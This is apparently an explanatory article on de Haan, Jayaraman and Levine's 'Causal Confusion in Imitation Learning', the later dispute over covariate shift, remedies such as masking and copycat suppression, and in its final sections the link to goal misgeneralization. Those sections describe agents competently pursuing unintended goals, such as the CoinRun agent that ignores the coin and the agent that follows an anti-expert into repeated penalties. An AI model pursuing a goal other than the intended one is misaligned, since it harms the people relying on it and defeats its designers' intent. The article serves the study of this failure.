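# Pim de Haan's "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" and its relation to goal misgeneralization

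## Why a policy that copies an expert can do worse with more information

Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine gave the name "causal confusion" to a failure in which a system trained to copy an expert can perform worse when it receives more information. De Haan's master's thesis on causal imitation learning, written as a visitor in Levine's robotics lab at Berkeley, led to a 2018 workshop paper and then to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). The machine learning conference NeurIPS chose the 2019 paper for an oral presentation, as it did with 0.5% of submissions. The paper still matters to AI alignment because causal confusion resembles goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training feedback was correct.

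### Copying, and what goes wrong with it

Imitation learning trains a system on examples of skilled behavior instead of on a reward. Behavioral cloning is its simplest form. Someone records an expert, such as a driver, and stores the available observations X(t) and the expert's action A(t) at each moment t. A neural network then learns to predict A(t) from X(t). The learned mapping from observations to actions is called a policy. In use, the policy receives X(t), and the system takes the action it predicts.

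A wrong turn of the steering wheel changes what the camera records a second later, whereas a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next. A policy trains on situations produced by the expert's driving, but in use it faces situations produced by its own driving, and the two can become increasingly different. This difference is called distributional shift, and researchers knew about it long before 2019.

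Understanding De Haan's contribution also requires two ideas from the study of causation, confounders and interventions. A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlated. Low air pressure lowers a barometer's needle and also brings rain, so a low needle predicts rain. But pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Pushing it is an intervention, written do(X), which sets a variable from outside regardless of its usual causes. The chance of rain is high given that the needle is low, but given do(needle low) it is just the ordinary chance of rain.

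De Haan and colleagues illustrate causal confusion with two driving models. Model A receives a camera image of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Model B has the same architecture and receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both models reach a low training error, but only model B drives well on the road.

When a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes. The brake light is still off in the frame that prompts this decision. It is on in the next frame, and the driver keeps braking until the road clears. The light is still on in the frame that prompts the driver to release the brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" therefore disagrees with the driver only twice per stop, at the start and at the end. In an imaginary recording of 1,000 frames with five stops, that makes ten disagreements, or 99% accuracy. The rule would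 score about the same on new recordings of the same driver.

When the rule controls the car, the light is off, so the car does not brake. The light therefore stays off, and the car hits the pedestrian. The light was an effect of braking, but model A treated it as a cause. An intervention would have exposed the error. If someone switched the light on by hand on an empty road, the human driver would ignore it.

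The same structure appears wherever one action follows another. Some components of an observation X(t) cause the expert's action. The rest are nuisance variables, which are correlated with the action but don't influence it. All of them depend on the previous observation and action, Z(t) = [X(t−1), A(t−1)]. In the car, Z(t) determines the brake light through the driver's last action, and it largely determines where the pedestrian now stands, which affects the driver's next action. Z(t) therefore confounds the light and the next action. This correlation is real while the expert is in control, which is why de Haan and colleagues call nuisance variables "true (not spurious) correlates" in the 2018 workshop version. Once the imitator takes over, A(t−1) is the imitator's action, so the light no longer indicates what the expert would do, although the pedestrian's position still does.

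The workshop version also distinguishes causal confusion from ordinary overfitting, in which a large model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones of the same kind. A causally confused policy does fine on such new examples, so the failure is hard to catch with the standard machine learning check of testing on held-out data.

### The evidence from 2019

To show the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained policies on five standard control tasks, with and without the previous action as an extra input. The tasks were MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" condition, they added the previous action as one number in MountainCar, three numbers in Hopper and a small symbol on the screen in the games. The learner was not given the positions of these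 numbers in the input. In the "original" condition, random noise replaced the numbers, and the game images were unchanged. Both conditions used the same network architectures and the same demonstrations, from experts trained by reinforcement learning.

With more demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's score. The confounded policies needed far more demonstrations to do so, or never did. All the policies had close to zero error on held-out expert data, so poor training does not explain the gap. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower validation loss than the original but earned less reward. The workshop version reports the same reversal for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, where the confounded policy did not improve as the dataset grew.

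These experiments are well controlled, but their nuisance variable was added deliberately. For a more natural example, the paper uses driving results that another group had already published. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. The policies received a front camera image and a computed overhead view, which in some versions also showed the car's recent path. They then drove in eight places that were not in the training data. Perplexity here measures how poorly a policy predicts the expert's recorded actions, so lower is better.

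| Overhead view | Own path shown | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North up | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North up | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows and call them strong evidence for causal confusion in realistic settings. The north-up rows, which they leave out, show the same pattern. Policies with history predicted the expert better but had roughly twice as many collisions or more, although the collision counts vary widely between runs (6.49 ± 5.72 with history against 3.38 ± 2.55 without).

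Still, de Haan's explanation is a reinterpretation of old data. Nobody in the driving study intervened on the history input to see what the expert would do. Wang and colleagues offered a different explanation, that behavioral cloning is prone to "overfitting to the expert's data distribution". The figures fit both explanations equally well.

### Is it really about causes?

Two years later, in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agreed that imitation learners fail in the way de Haan and colleagues had described, but disagreed about the cause. The disagreement was friendly, and each group thanked at least one member of the other in its paper.

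Their argument starts from Judea Pearl's definition, under which a state s and an action a are unconfounded exactly when P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s), that is, when setting s would teach us the same thing about a as observing s. The alleged confounder, Z(t), consists of the previous state and the previous action, and the data contain both. Since nothing is hidden, they argue, the equality holds and there is no true confounder. Behavioral cloning therefore estimates the right quantity, P(a | s). Given unlimited data that cover every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's policy, it will find that policy.

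If a cloned policy fails anyway, either there was too little data or the model was misspecified, meaning that no setting of the network matches the expert. Some prediction error then remains, and it is unevenly distributed because the network comes to rely on features that predict the action well but are also affected by its own actions. Spencer and colleagues call the result covariate shift, which is distributional shift in a policy's inputs. If a policy errs with probability ε at each of T steps, independent errors would add up to about Tε. But an early error can lead to errors at every later step, so the worst case grows as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this raises the expected number of bad steps from about 0.1 to about 10.

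The equality in this argument holds for the observation as a whole, but not for a single component. In de Haan's diagram, Z(t) affects the expert's action only through the components of X(t), so fixing all of them removes the confounding. Fixing one does not. For example, a lit brake light is strong evidence that the driver is braking, but it is no evidence if we switched it on ourselves. The two groups are largely talking about different quantities. No one disputes that the state was fully observed. The workshop version states this, and *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) repeats it when distinguishing its problem from the 2019 one.

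The objection then depends mostly on coverage, because the data define P(a | s) only for situations that occur in them. To separate the light from the pedestrian, a learner needs frames with one but not the other, and my imaginary recording had ten such frames in a thousand.

Demonstrations from a competent expert tend to include few cases that separate the true causes of the expert's actions from variables that only correlate with them, because such an expert acts smoothly and rarely gets into odd situations. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input shared with the expert's next action. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Nobody could identify the nuisance variable from those numbers alone. More data of the same kind helps only if it includes more of the rare cases that separate the two.

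Spencer and colleagues also reran standard benchmarks with 25 expert demonstrations, and plain cloning did well. It scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3258 on Hopper against the expert's 3554. They write that cloning had done poorly in earlier papers, including de Haan's, but got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks.

Their appendix complicates this, because the policies behind those headline scores did not receive the previous action. They therefore correspond to de Haan's original condition, in which cloning already worked. A separate column gives scores with the previous action added. MountainCar scores −105.4, so the extra input did no harm there, which supports Spencer and colleagues. But Walker2d drops from 5349 to 4451, with a wide spread between runs, and Ant, a four-legged robot, drops from 3353 to 2919. The column has no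 figure for Hopper. Better training may well shrink the effect on simple tasks, but the rerun did not include the Atari games, so it leaves the Pong result untouched. Spencer and colleagues themselves consider these benchmarks too easy to show the failures that engineers meet in real driving.

### When something is hidden

Spencer and colleagues concede that cloning performs poorly, even with unlimited data, when a confounder is unobserved. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, first published in 2020, show that cloning achieves the same reward as the expert if the imitator observes every direct cause of the expert's action and no hidden factor influences both that action and something else in the system. Spencer and colleagues cite this result in support of their own position. Zhang and colleagues also show that, more generally, the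 causal diagram alone guarantees that imitation is possible if and only if some set of observed variables blocks every non-causal path between the action and the reward. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend this condition to sequences of decisions.

Their example of a failure is a driver filmed by a drone. The drone records positions and speeds (Z) but does not record the tail light of the car in front (L), which the driver uses. Let every variable be 0 or 1, let U be a coin flip independent of Z, and let L differ from Z exactly when U = 1. The driver accelerates (X = 1) exactly when L equals Z, that is, when U = 0. The reward is 1 whenever X differs from U, so the driver always earns 1. But in the drone's data, X looks like a coin flip whatever Z is, so a perfect clone flips a coin and earns 0.5 on average, however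 much footage it is trained on.

A policy with memory could work out the hidden fact from what has happened so far, but Vuorio and colleagues explain that cloning can make it mistake its own actions for evidence about that fact. Human drivers who know the forecast slow down on invisible ice, so a cloned policy with memory can infer from its own high speed that there is no ice. They also give a numerical example, a slot machine with five arms, one of them good. The expert knows which arm is good and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. The good arm pays out with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. Suppose the clone pulls an arm at random and gets nothing. It treats the pull as though the expert had made it, so its weight for "this arm is good" is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15, against 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075 for each of the other four. Its belief that the arm is good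 therefore rises from 1/5 to 1/3 after a loss. Treating the pull as an intervention removes the factors 0.6 and 0.1, and the belief correctly falls to 1/13.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found the corresponding behavior in a similar game, where in some settings the clone picked an arm and kept choosing it despite 2,000 steps of feedback. Two of them had also co-written the 2021 objection, and they still classify de Haan's paper under covariate shift. But they derive the correct belief with Pearl's do-notation, so both sides now use the same mathematics, at least for hidden information.

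### Where the two accounts part

Both accounts predict that cloning works with full coverage, enough data and no hidden variables. They differ on what makes an input harmful. If the policy fails because it mistakes correlates for causes, removing the nuisance variable should fix it without new data, and a policy that uses only true causes should keep working. If it fails because of feedback, a policy that uses only true causes can still drift off course, but a nuisance variable should become harmless once training includes the situations that the policy's own actions produce.

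There is evidence for both accounts. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" (2019) reports that removing the previous action from the input restored performance when the policy was trained on the same demonstrations. But an appendix reports that the extra input made no significant difference to generative adversarial imitation learning, a method that trains on the imitator's own runs. The feedback account predicts this result.

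In newer experiments too, choosing the right inputs was necessary but did not stop small errors from compounding. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, built simulated mazes in which a hidden wind disturbs a robot's compass. Methods that used every available input almost never reached the goal. Cloning restricted to causally safe inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, but 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% in a still longer task with a humanoid robot.

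A robot experiment in *BPP*, by Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), is harder to classify. The robot had to enter a seven-digit code, which required tracking how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers added a training task that made the network predict this number. Its accuracy rose on held-out expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The added task targeted the right cause, but the network learned to infer it from cues that held only in the expert's recordings. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the failure to coverage, as Spencer and colleagues would, because expert demonstrations contain only a small fraction of the histories that a robot can produce. But the symptom is the one de Haan described, in which the policy scores better on the expert's data and performs worse when it controls the robot.

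## Finding the true causes by testing candidate policies

A causally confused policy passes the usual test on held-out recordings, so more of the same testing won't show which inputs to remove. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, experimented with different subsets, and kept the one that worked best.

### Why recordings are not enough

A causal graph here is a list with one yes-or-no entry per input, recording whether that input influences the expert's action. One can treat any shift in the situations a policy encounters as an intervention on its inputs, so a policy that is robust to every such shift must get p(A | do(X)) right for every setting of the inputs X. By Proposition 1 of the 2019 paper, a model that agrees with the expert on p(A | do(X)) everywhere must have the expert's causal graph, provided the model is faithful, meaning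 that variables are statistically independent only where the graph implies it.

The proof uses the fact that setting X from outside cuts every arrow into X, including the arrows from the past that tied the brake light to braking. After the cut, an input can be related to the action only through its own arrow to the action, so the inputs that are independent of the action are exactly those without an arrow. Two models that agree on every intervention therefore agree on which inputs have arrows, so they have the same graph. Faithfulness excludes unusual cases, such as an expert who brakes when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, where neither coin alone carries any information about braking. The result implies that a wrong graph guarantees an error under some intervention, but a network with the right graph may still compute the wrong function of the right inputs.

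Inferring the causal graph from the recordings alone would take less effort than testing policies. Causal discovery algorithms attempt this by testing for independence, but these tests can reject true causes. In de Haan's diagram, an input is a cause if and only if it carries information about the action beyond what the previous state and action provide. The brake light correctly fails this test because it adds nothing once we know that the driver was braking a moment ago. The car's position and velocity in MountainCar are true causes, but they fail too, because the simulator computes them exactly from the previous position, velocity and action.

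| MountainCar input | Information about the action (bits) | Information beyond Z (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Nuisance variable | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The right-hand column is close to zero throughout, so a discovery algorithm would find no cause of the expert's action. If it ranked the inputs anyway, it would put the nuisance variable first. These recordings violate faithfulness, which Proposition 1 assumes. The proposition still holds because it concerns inputs set from outside, which are no longer determined by the past. De Haan and colleagues expect the same problem in realistic tasks, where a car's frame never changes in the camera image and a robot's goal stays fixed for a whole episode.

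### One network for every hypothesis

With n inputs there are 2^n possible graphs. Hopper has 14 inputs, including the previous action, and so 16,384 graphs, which is far too many to train a separate network for each. The graph-parameterized policy is instead a single network, f([X ⊙ G, G]), where G is a list of n zeros and ones. The product X ⊙ G sets every input outside the graph to zero, and appending G lets the network distinguish an input that happens to be zero from one that the mask removed. Training needs only the demonstrations. Each example comes with a random G, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs. The trained network can then act as the policy for any of the 2^n graphs.

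The next stage scores the graphs. If an expert is available, the system runs the policies of randomly chosen graphs and records the states they reach. It measures how much the candidate policies disagree in each state by how far their predictions lie from the average, and asks the expert for the right action only where they disagree most. In the driving example, they would disagree when a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off, because policies that rely on the light would drive on and policies that rely on the pedestrian would brake. A graph scores well if its policy matches the expert's answers. Without an expert, the system picks a graph, runs its policy for a whole episode, and records the total reward.

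Trying every graph would still take too long, so the method uses regression to fit a linear score, w·G + b, to the results so far. It then draws the next graph with probability proportional to exp(w·G/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. Because the score is linear, the draw includes each input independently with probability σ(wᵢ/τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The method estimates n + 1 numbers instead of 2^n. At the end it keeps the most probable graph, which contains every input with a positive weight.

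In an invented example, the inputs are position, velocity and previous action, the fitted weights are (2, 3, −2), and the temperature is 1. The inclusion probabilities are σ(2) = 0.88, σ(3) = 0.95 and σ(−2) = 0.12. The graph (1, 1, 0), which uses position and velocity but ignores the previous action, has probability 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.88, or about 0.74. The next most likely graphs, one using all three inputs and one using velocity alone, have probabilities of about 0.10 each. Roughly three episodes in four would test the most likely graph, and the rest would test other graphs.

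A linear score cannot represent an input that helps only in combination with another. For example, position might help only when velocity is also included. This limitation did no visible harm on the tasks in the paper.

### What the experiments showed, and what they cost

On MountainCar and Hopper, running candidate policies identified the correct causal graph within tens of episodes and brought the reward close to that of a policy that never received the previous action. On Hopper, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its runs from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well.

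Querying the expert closed only part of the gap, but it took fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method, which asks the expert to label states the imitator reaches and then retrains the imitator on those labels. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

An Atari screen has no separate entries for the ball, the paddles and the printed symbol for the previous action, so De Haan and colleagues first trained a variational autoencoder. This network compresses each image into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the image, and the version they used encourages each number to capture one independent feature. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Compression lowered the reward somewhat. Relative to that lower baseline, running candidate policies recovered all the reward lost to causal confusion on Pong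 and UpNDown and much of it on Enduro. To check the method on Pong, they replaced the numbers it had labeled as nuisance with random values and rebuilt the image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, and the symbol changed.

Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. The paper's explanation is that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

The method also depends on inputs that separate causes from nuisance variables. To test this, the researchers rotated MountainCar's three inputs by a random angle. Each rotated input mixed position, velocity and previous action, so no mask could remove the previous action alone. The reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. The paper reports no spread for these figures, so the smaller drop could be partly noise.

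The bigger obstacle is practical, because a car has to drive with the brake-light policy to learn from rewards that the policy is bad. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" asked whether it is safe to run a half-trained imitator in the real world, and doubted that experts can reliably say what they would do in a situation presented out of context. Another asked whether the lesson was to leave past actions out of the input. That works when someone knows which input is the problem, but according to the published paper, real tasks often have no clean "original" set of observations to return to. All three reviewers nevertheless praised the work, and one raised their score after reading the authors' response.

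### Doing without experts, rewards and separate inputs

Most later remedies drop some of these requirements but add a different one. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues, including de Haan's co-author Jayaraman, needed neither an expert on call nor trial runs. They instead assumed that they knew the nuisance variable, which was the previous action.

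Wen and colleagues named this case the copycat problem. For example, an expert driver waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy can infer the previous action from the last two frames and repeat it, which matches the expert at every moment except when the light changes. When that policy controls the car, it never drives off. To detect such copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated robot tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. Some cloned policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, never started moving.

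The remedy removes only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't share. Removing all of it would make the next action harder for the policy to predict, because the two actions are similar. One network encodes the recent observations, and an adversary predicts the previous action from the encoding. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so removing information that the next action already reveals doesn't help the encoder. A penalty on the amount of information in the encoding also discourages other irrelevant detail.

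The researchers also tested the 2019 method, using 100 trial runs. The table shows average rewards on the four tasks where the method could run. In these versions of the tasks, a single frame shows no velocities.

| Task | Cloning, one frame | Cloning, two frames | 2019 method | Adversarial method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 145 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −68 | −54 | −10 |
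| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 474 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 714 | 1250 | 1336 |

The 2019 method did worse than plain cloning from two frames on all four tasks, and the inputs for two other tasks, Ant and Humanoid, were too large for it. The method needs separate inputs, and Wen and colleagues attribute its poor results to the autoencoder's failure to provide them. Their own method did not significantly improve results on tasks with camera images.

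*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, a method for image inputs that does not require knowing the nuisance variable. An autoencoder assigns each region of an image one of 512 codes, and regions that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same code. During training, OREO picks codes at random and hides every region that has them, so the policy cannot depend too heavily on any one object. On 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, OREO averaged 105.6% of human performance, compared with 73.2% for plain behavioral cloning. The median score rose much less, from 44.1% to 51.2%. In a driving simulator, the success rate on routes with moving obstacles rose from 18% to 30%.

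Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that OREO weakens the influence of a nuisance variable without identifying or removing it. They return to the goal of finding a mask. Their experiment needs control over how each demonstration starts, but no expert queries or rewards. They choose the starting state at random so that nothing in the past can link it to a nuisance variable. They then mask each observed feature unless some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's next few actions.

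Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with unlimited demonstrations, this procedure never masks a true cause, though it may leave a nuisance variable unmasked. In a pole-balancing task, it performed almost as well as masking the nuisance variable by hand. It fell further short of manual masking on a two-jointed arm, probably because the autoencoder had not fully separated the features. The method also requires a record of the underlying state, which a simulator can provide but camera images alone do not.

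De Haan's later work with Vuorio and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024) drops a different assumption, that the imitator observes everything relevant. It addresses the imitator that treats its own speed as evidence that there is no ice. They first explore the environment with a policy that has no access to the hidden fact. Since this policy's actions carry no information about that fact, an inference network trained on these runs must learn to estimate it from how the environment responds. They then use the network to label the expert's recordings with its estimates, and train a policy to copy the expert given those labels. In use, the system alternates between updating its estimate and acting on it.

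Vuorio and colleagues tested their method on a lunar lander whose engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden goal. It clearly beat plain cloning on all three tasks, and it matched DAgger on two and came close on the third without querying the expert. The method needs access to the environment and assumes that the hidden fact stays constant throughout an episode, which would not be true of an icy patch on a long road. They also prove that recordings alone can suffice in principle, but only if there are infinitely many demonstrations, each is infinitely long, and each visits every combination of state and action infinitely often.

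### Does history still hurt?

Since 2019, many robot policies have become diffusion policies, which refine random noise step by step into a sequence of actions. Including history in their input can still make them perform worse, but in recent tests the drop depended heavily on the amount of data and the network design.

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test for copycats, which measures how predictable a policy's actions are from its earlier ones. Older policies that predict a single best action still copied their earlier actions more than the expert did, while diffusion policies' actions depended on earlier ones far less than the expert's. Only the diffusion policies' success clearly dropped when they received 16 time steps of history, so copying cannot explain that drop. Torne and colleagues' remedy is to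 train the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones, which forces it to retain information about them. This is nearly the opposite of the 2020 adversarial method, which was designed to remove that information.

On real robots, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that adding history lowered the success rate from 40% to 25% when the robot had to move two handfuls of marshmallows, and from 11.1% to zero when it had to search drawers for a key. History helped on two other tasks, but the average fell slightly, from 14.4% to 12.8%. The robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Giving the policy only a few key moments, which a vision-language model picked out, raised the average to 53.6%. On the one task where the researchers varied the amount of data, ordinary history worked as well as key moments once there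 were enough demonstrations.

*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic test, reports more encouraging results from nearly 200 trained policies. With half the usual amount of data, longer histories lowered success on two of three tasks that don't require memory. With twice the usual amount, the drop was smaller, and on one of those two tasks it was no longer statistically significant. The type of network that Torne's group had used often failed badly with long histories. With a better design, 100 demonstrations were enough for a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task, although the robot and setting differed from Sobol Mark's.

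When long-history policies failed in this study, they usually mishandled the object rather than forgot what to do. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the policies overfit to limited data and that distributional shift then grew, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' account. Agarwal's group adds that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

There is less direct evidence about history for vision-language-action models, which adapt large pretrained models to control robots, because many general-purpose robot policies leave it out. These policies can still be causally confused. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that readings of a robot's own body position can serve as an easier cue and lead policies to underuse the camera. In *Unmasking the Illusion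 of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots learned to pack a fast-food order from demonstrations that always began with two burgers on the table. The operator packed one burger and then the fries, so the models learned to treat the sight of one remaining burger as the signal to pack fries, whether or not they had packed a burger. Leaving out history cannot remove that cue, because it is in the current image.

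## How causal confusion relates to goal misgeneralization

A causally confused policy matches the expert's recorded actions but fails when it takes control. Alignment researchers worry about a narrower failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, using agents that learn from rewards instead of an expert's examples.

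### Two definitions and a coin

Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

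Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, R, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioral objective, R′, which is the reward the agent seems to pursue. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimizing an R′ that differs from R. If the agent instead gets stuck or dies, the failure is capability misgeneralization.

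The formal definition makes "appears to optimize" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. The quantity p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if it came from something pursuing a reward, averaged over the possible rewards. The quantity p_dev(τ) is its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without pursuing anything, averaged over the possible rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and otherwise wandered at random. The calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, so the CoinRun agent is judged by its visible behavior instead.

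*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for any learning system. A model is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. This definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

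Langosco's definition of goal misgeneralization is written for reinforcement learning, whereas Shah's also covers behavioral cloning, which has no reward. Shah's excludes systems that could not do the intended task even with some tuning, but Langosco's might include them.

It can take an experiment to find out which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall, and in training the two always coincided. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, which in de Haan's terms is an intervention. The agent passed through the wall and kept going right all 114 times that it got there. Yet the "critic", the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one training run had produced two different proxies for the coin.

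Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the original agent earned almost as much reward when the coin was invisible, so it was probably hitting the coin by accident. Varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

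### The case for calling the 2019 paper a precursor

The resemblance to the brake-light car begins with the training data. In almost every frame, the brake light is on if a pedestrian is present and off if not, and the coin is at the right-hand end of every level. Only the pedestrian causes the driver to brake, and only the coin causes the reward. Langosco and colleagues list as a precondition for goal misgeneralization that some proxy correlates with the intended objective in training and diverges from it later. De Haan's nuisance variable is also a proxy, but for a cause of the expert's action instead of a source of reward. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect in either case. In a maze game where the cheese appeared at random within a region in one corner, agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

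Ordinary testing misses this failure too, because new CoinRun levels with the coin at the end contain the same correlation.

De Haan's paper was also early in describing how a policy can cause the change that makes it fail. In CoinRun the experimenters moved the coin, whereas the brake-light car keeps its own light off by failing to brake. Shah and colleagues apply goal misgeneralization to shifts that an agent causes itself, and present this as new. In one of their examples, a grid world, an agent earns points for apples and loses points when monsters catch it. Shields destroy monsters, so collecting shields helps while monsters are around. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters nearby. In 200-step episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen the world without monsters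 and did not make this mistake.

The proposed remedies are also similar. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many functions that fit the training data and deferring to people where these functions disagree. De Haan's expert queries, which target such disagreements, implement this idea on a small scale.

### Where the brake-light car falls short

Shah and colleagues required their examples to meet three criteria. The system must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, it must still show clear capabilities there, and it must be possible to attribute a goal to it, meaning some non-trivial task on which it scores close to the maximum.

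The car behaves badly, but it is doubtful that it keeps its capabilities. It may still steer well, but it has lost the ability to stop for pedestrians, which is the skill in question. It is even harder to attribute a goal to the car. It follows the rule "brake when the light is on" perfectly, but every policy does whatever it does perfectly, which is why the task has to be non-trivial. By Langosco's test, a fixed rule from light to brake is close to a textbook case of a device. The copycat policies that never started moving are even clearer cases of capability misgeneralization.

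Unlike the car, an agent in Shah's paper pursued the wrong goal competently. It had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed every episode, and it was rewarded only for its own visits. A partner that knew the order was often present during training, so the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skillfully around obstacles and collected penalty after penalty, even though it could observe its past rewards. It did far worse than a random policy would have. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and lost much less reward. Goal misgeneralization worries people more than ordinary failure because an agent that is competent at the wrong task can do worse than an incompetent one.

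That agent learned to imitate through rewards, but behavioral cloning could produce the same result. Suppose a warehouse robot is trained on recordings of a worker who reads the label on each parcel and carries it to the right shelf. A lamp also lights up above that shelf, though the worker never looks at it, and the robot learns to go to the lit shelf. In a second warehouse, lamps mark shelves that are full. The robot still weaves between people and forklifts, but it delivers every parcel to a full shelf. It behaves badly, its skills are intact, and its goal is easy to state, so it meets Shah's definition of goal misgeneralization if a little tuning could get it to follow the labels. It is also causally confused in de Haan's sense, because the lamp is a nuisance variable.

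Causal confusion can become goal misgeneralization when the input a policy wrongly relies on determines a destination that the rest of the policy then works toward. If the input only affects when the policy performs an action, as the brake light does, the policy usually just fails.

Not all goal misgeneralization comes from mistaking a correlate for a cause. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and in each example the model asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it asked questions such as "What's 6?", although its instructions were to answer once it knew every value. The error arose because the examples never included a case in which the model should ask nothing,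 not because a nuisance variable had misled it about a cause.

Training on the system's own behavior also affects the two failures differently. In de Haan's experiments, adding the previous action to the imitator's input did no significant harm when the imitator trained on its own runs. The CoinRun agent trained only on its own runs, with a correct reward, and still learned the wrong goal, because going right led to the coin in every level it trained on. The 2019 paper identified the ambiguity in the data, but its main examples are failures that training on the system's own runs can correct. This is the best reason to treat the paper as a precursor to work on goal misgeneralization and not as an early description of it.

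### Who connected the two

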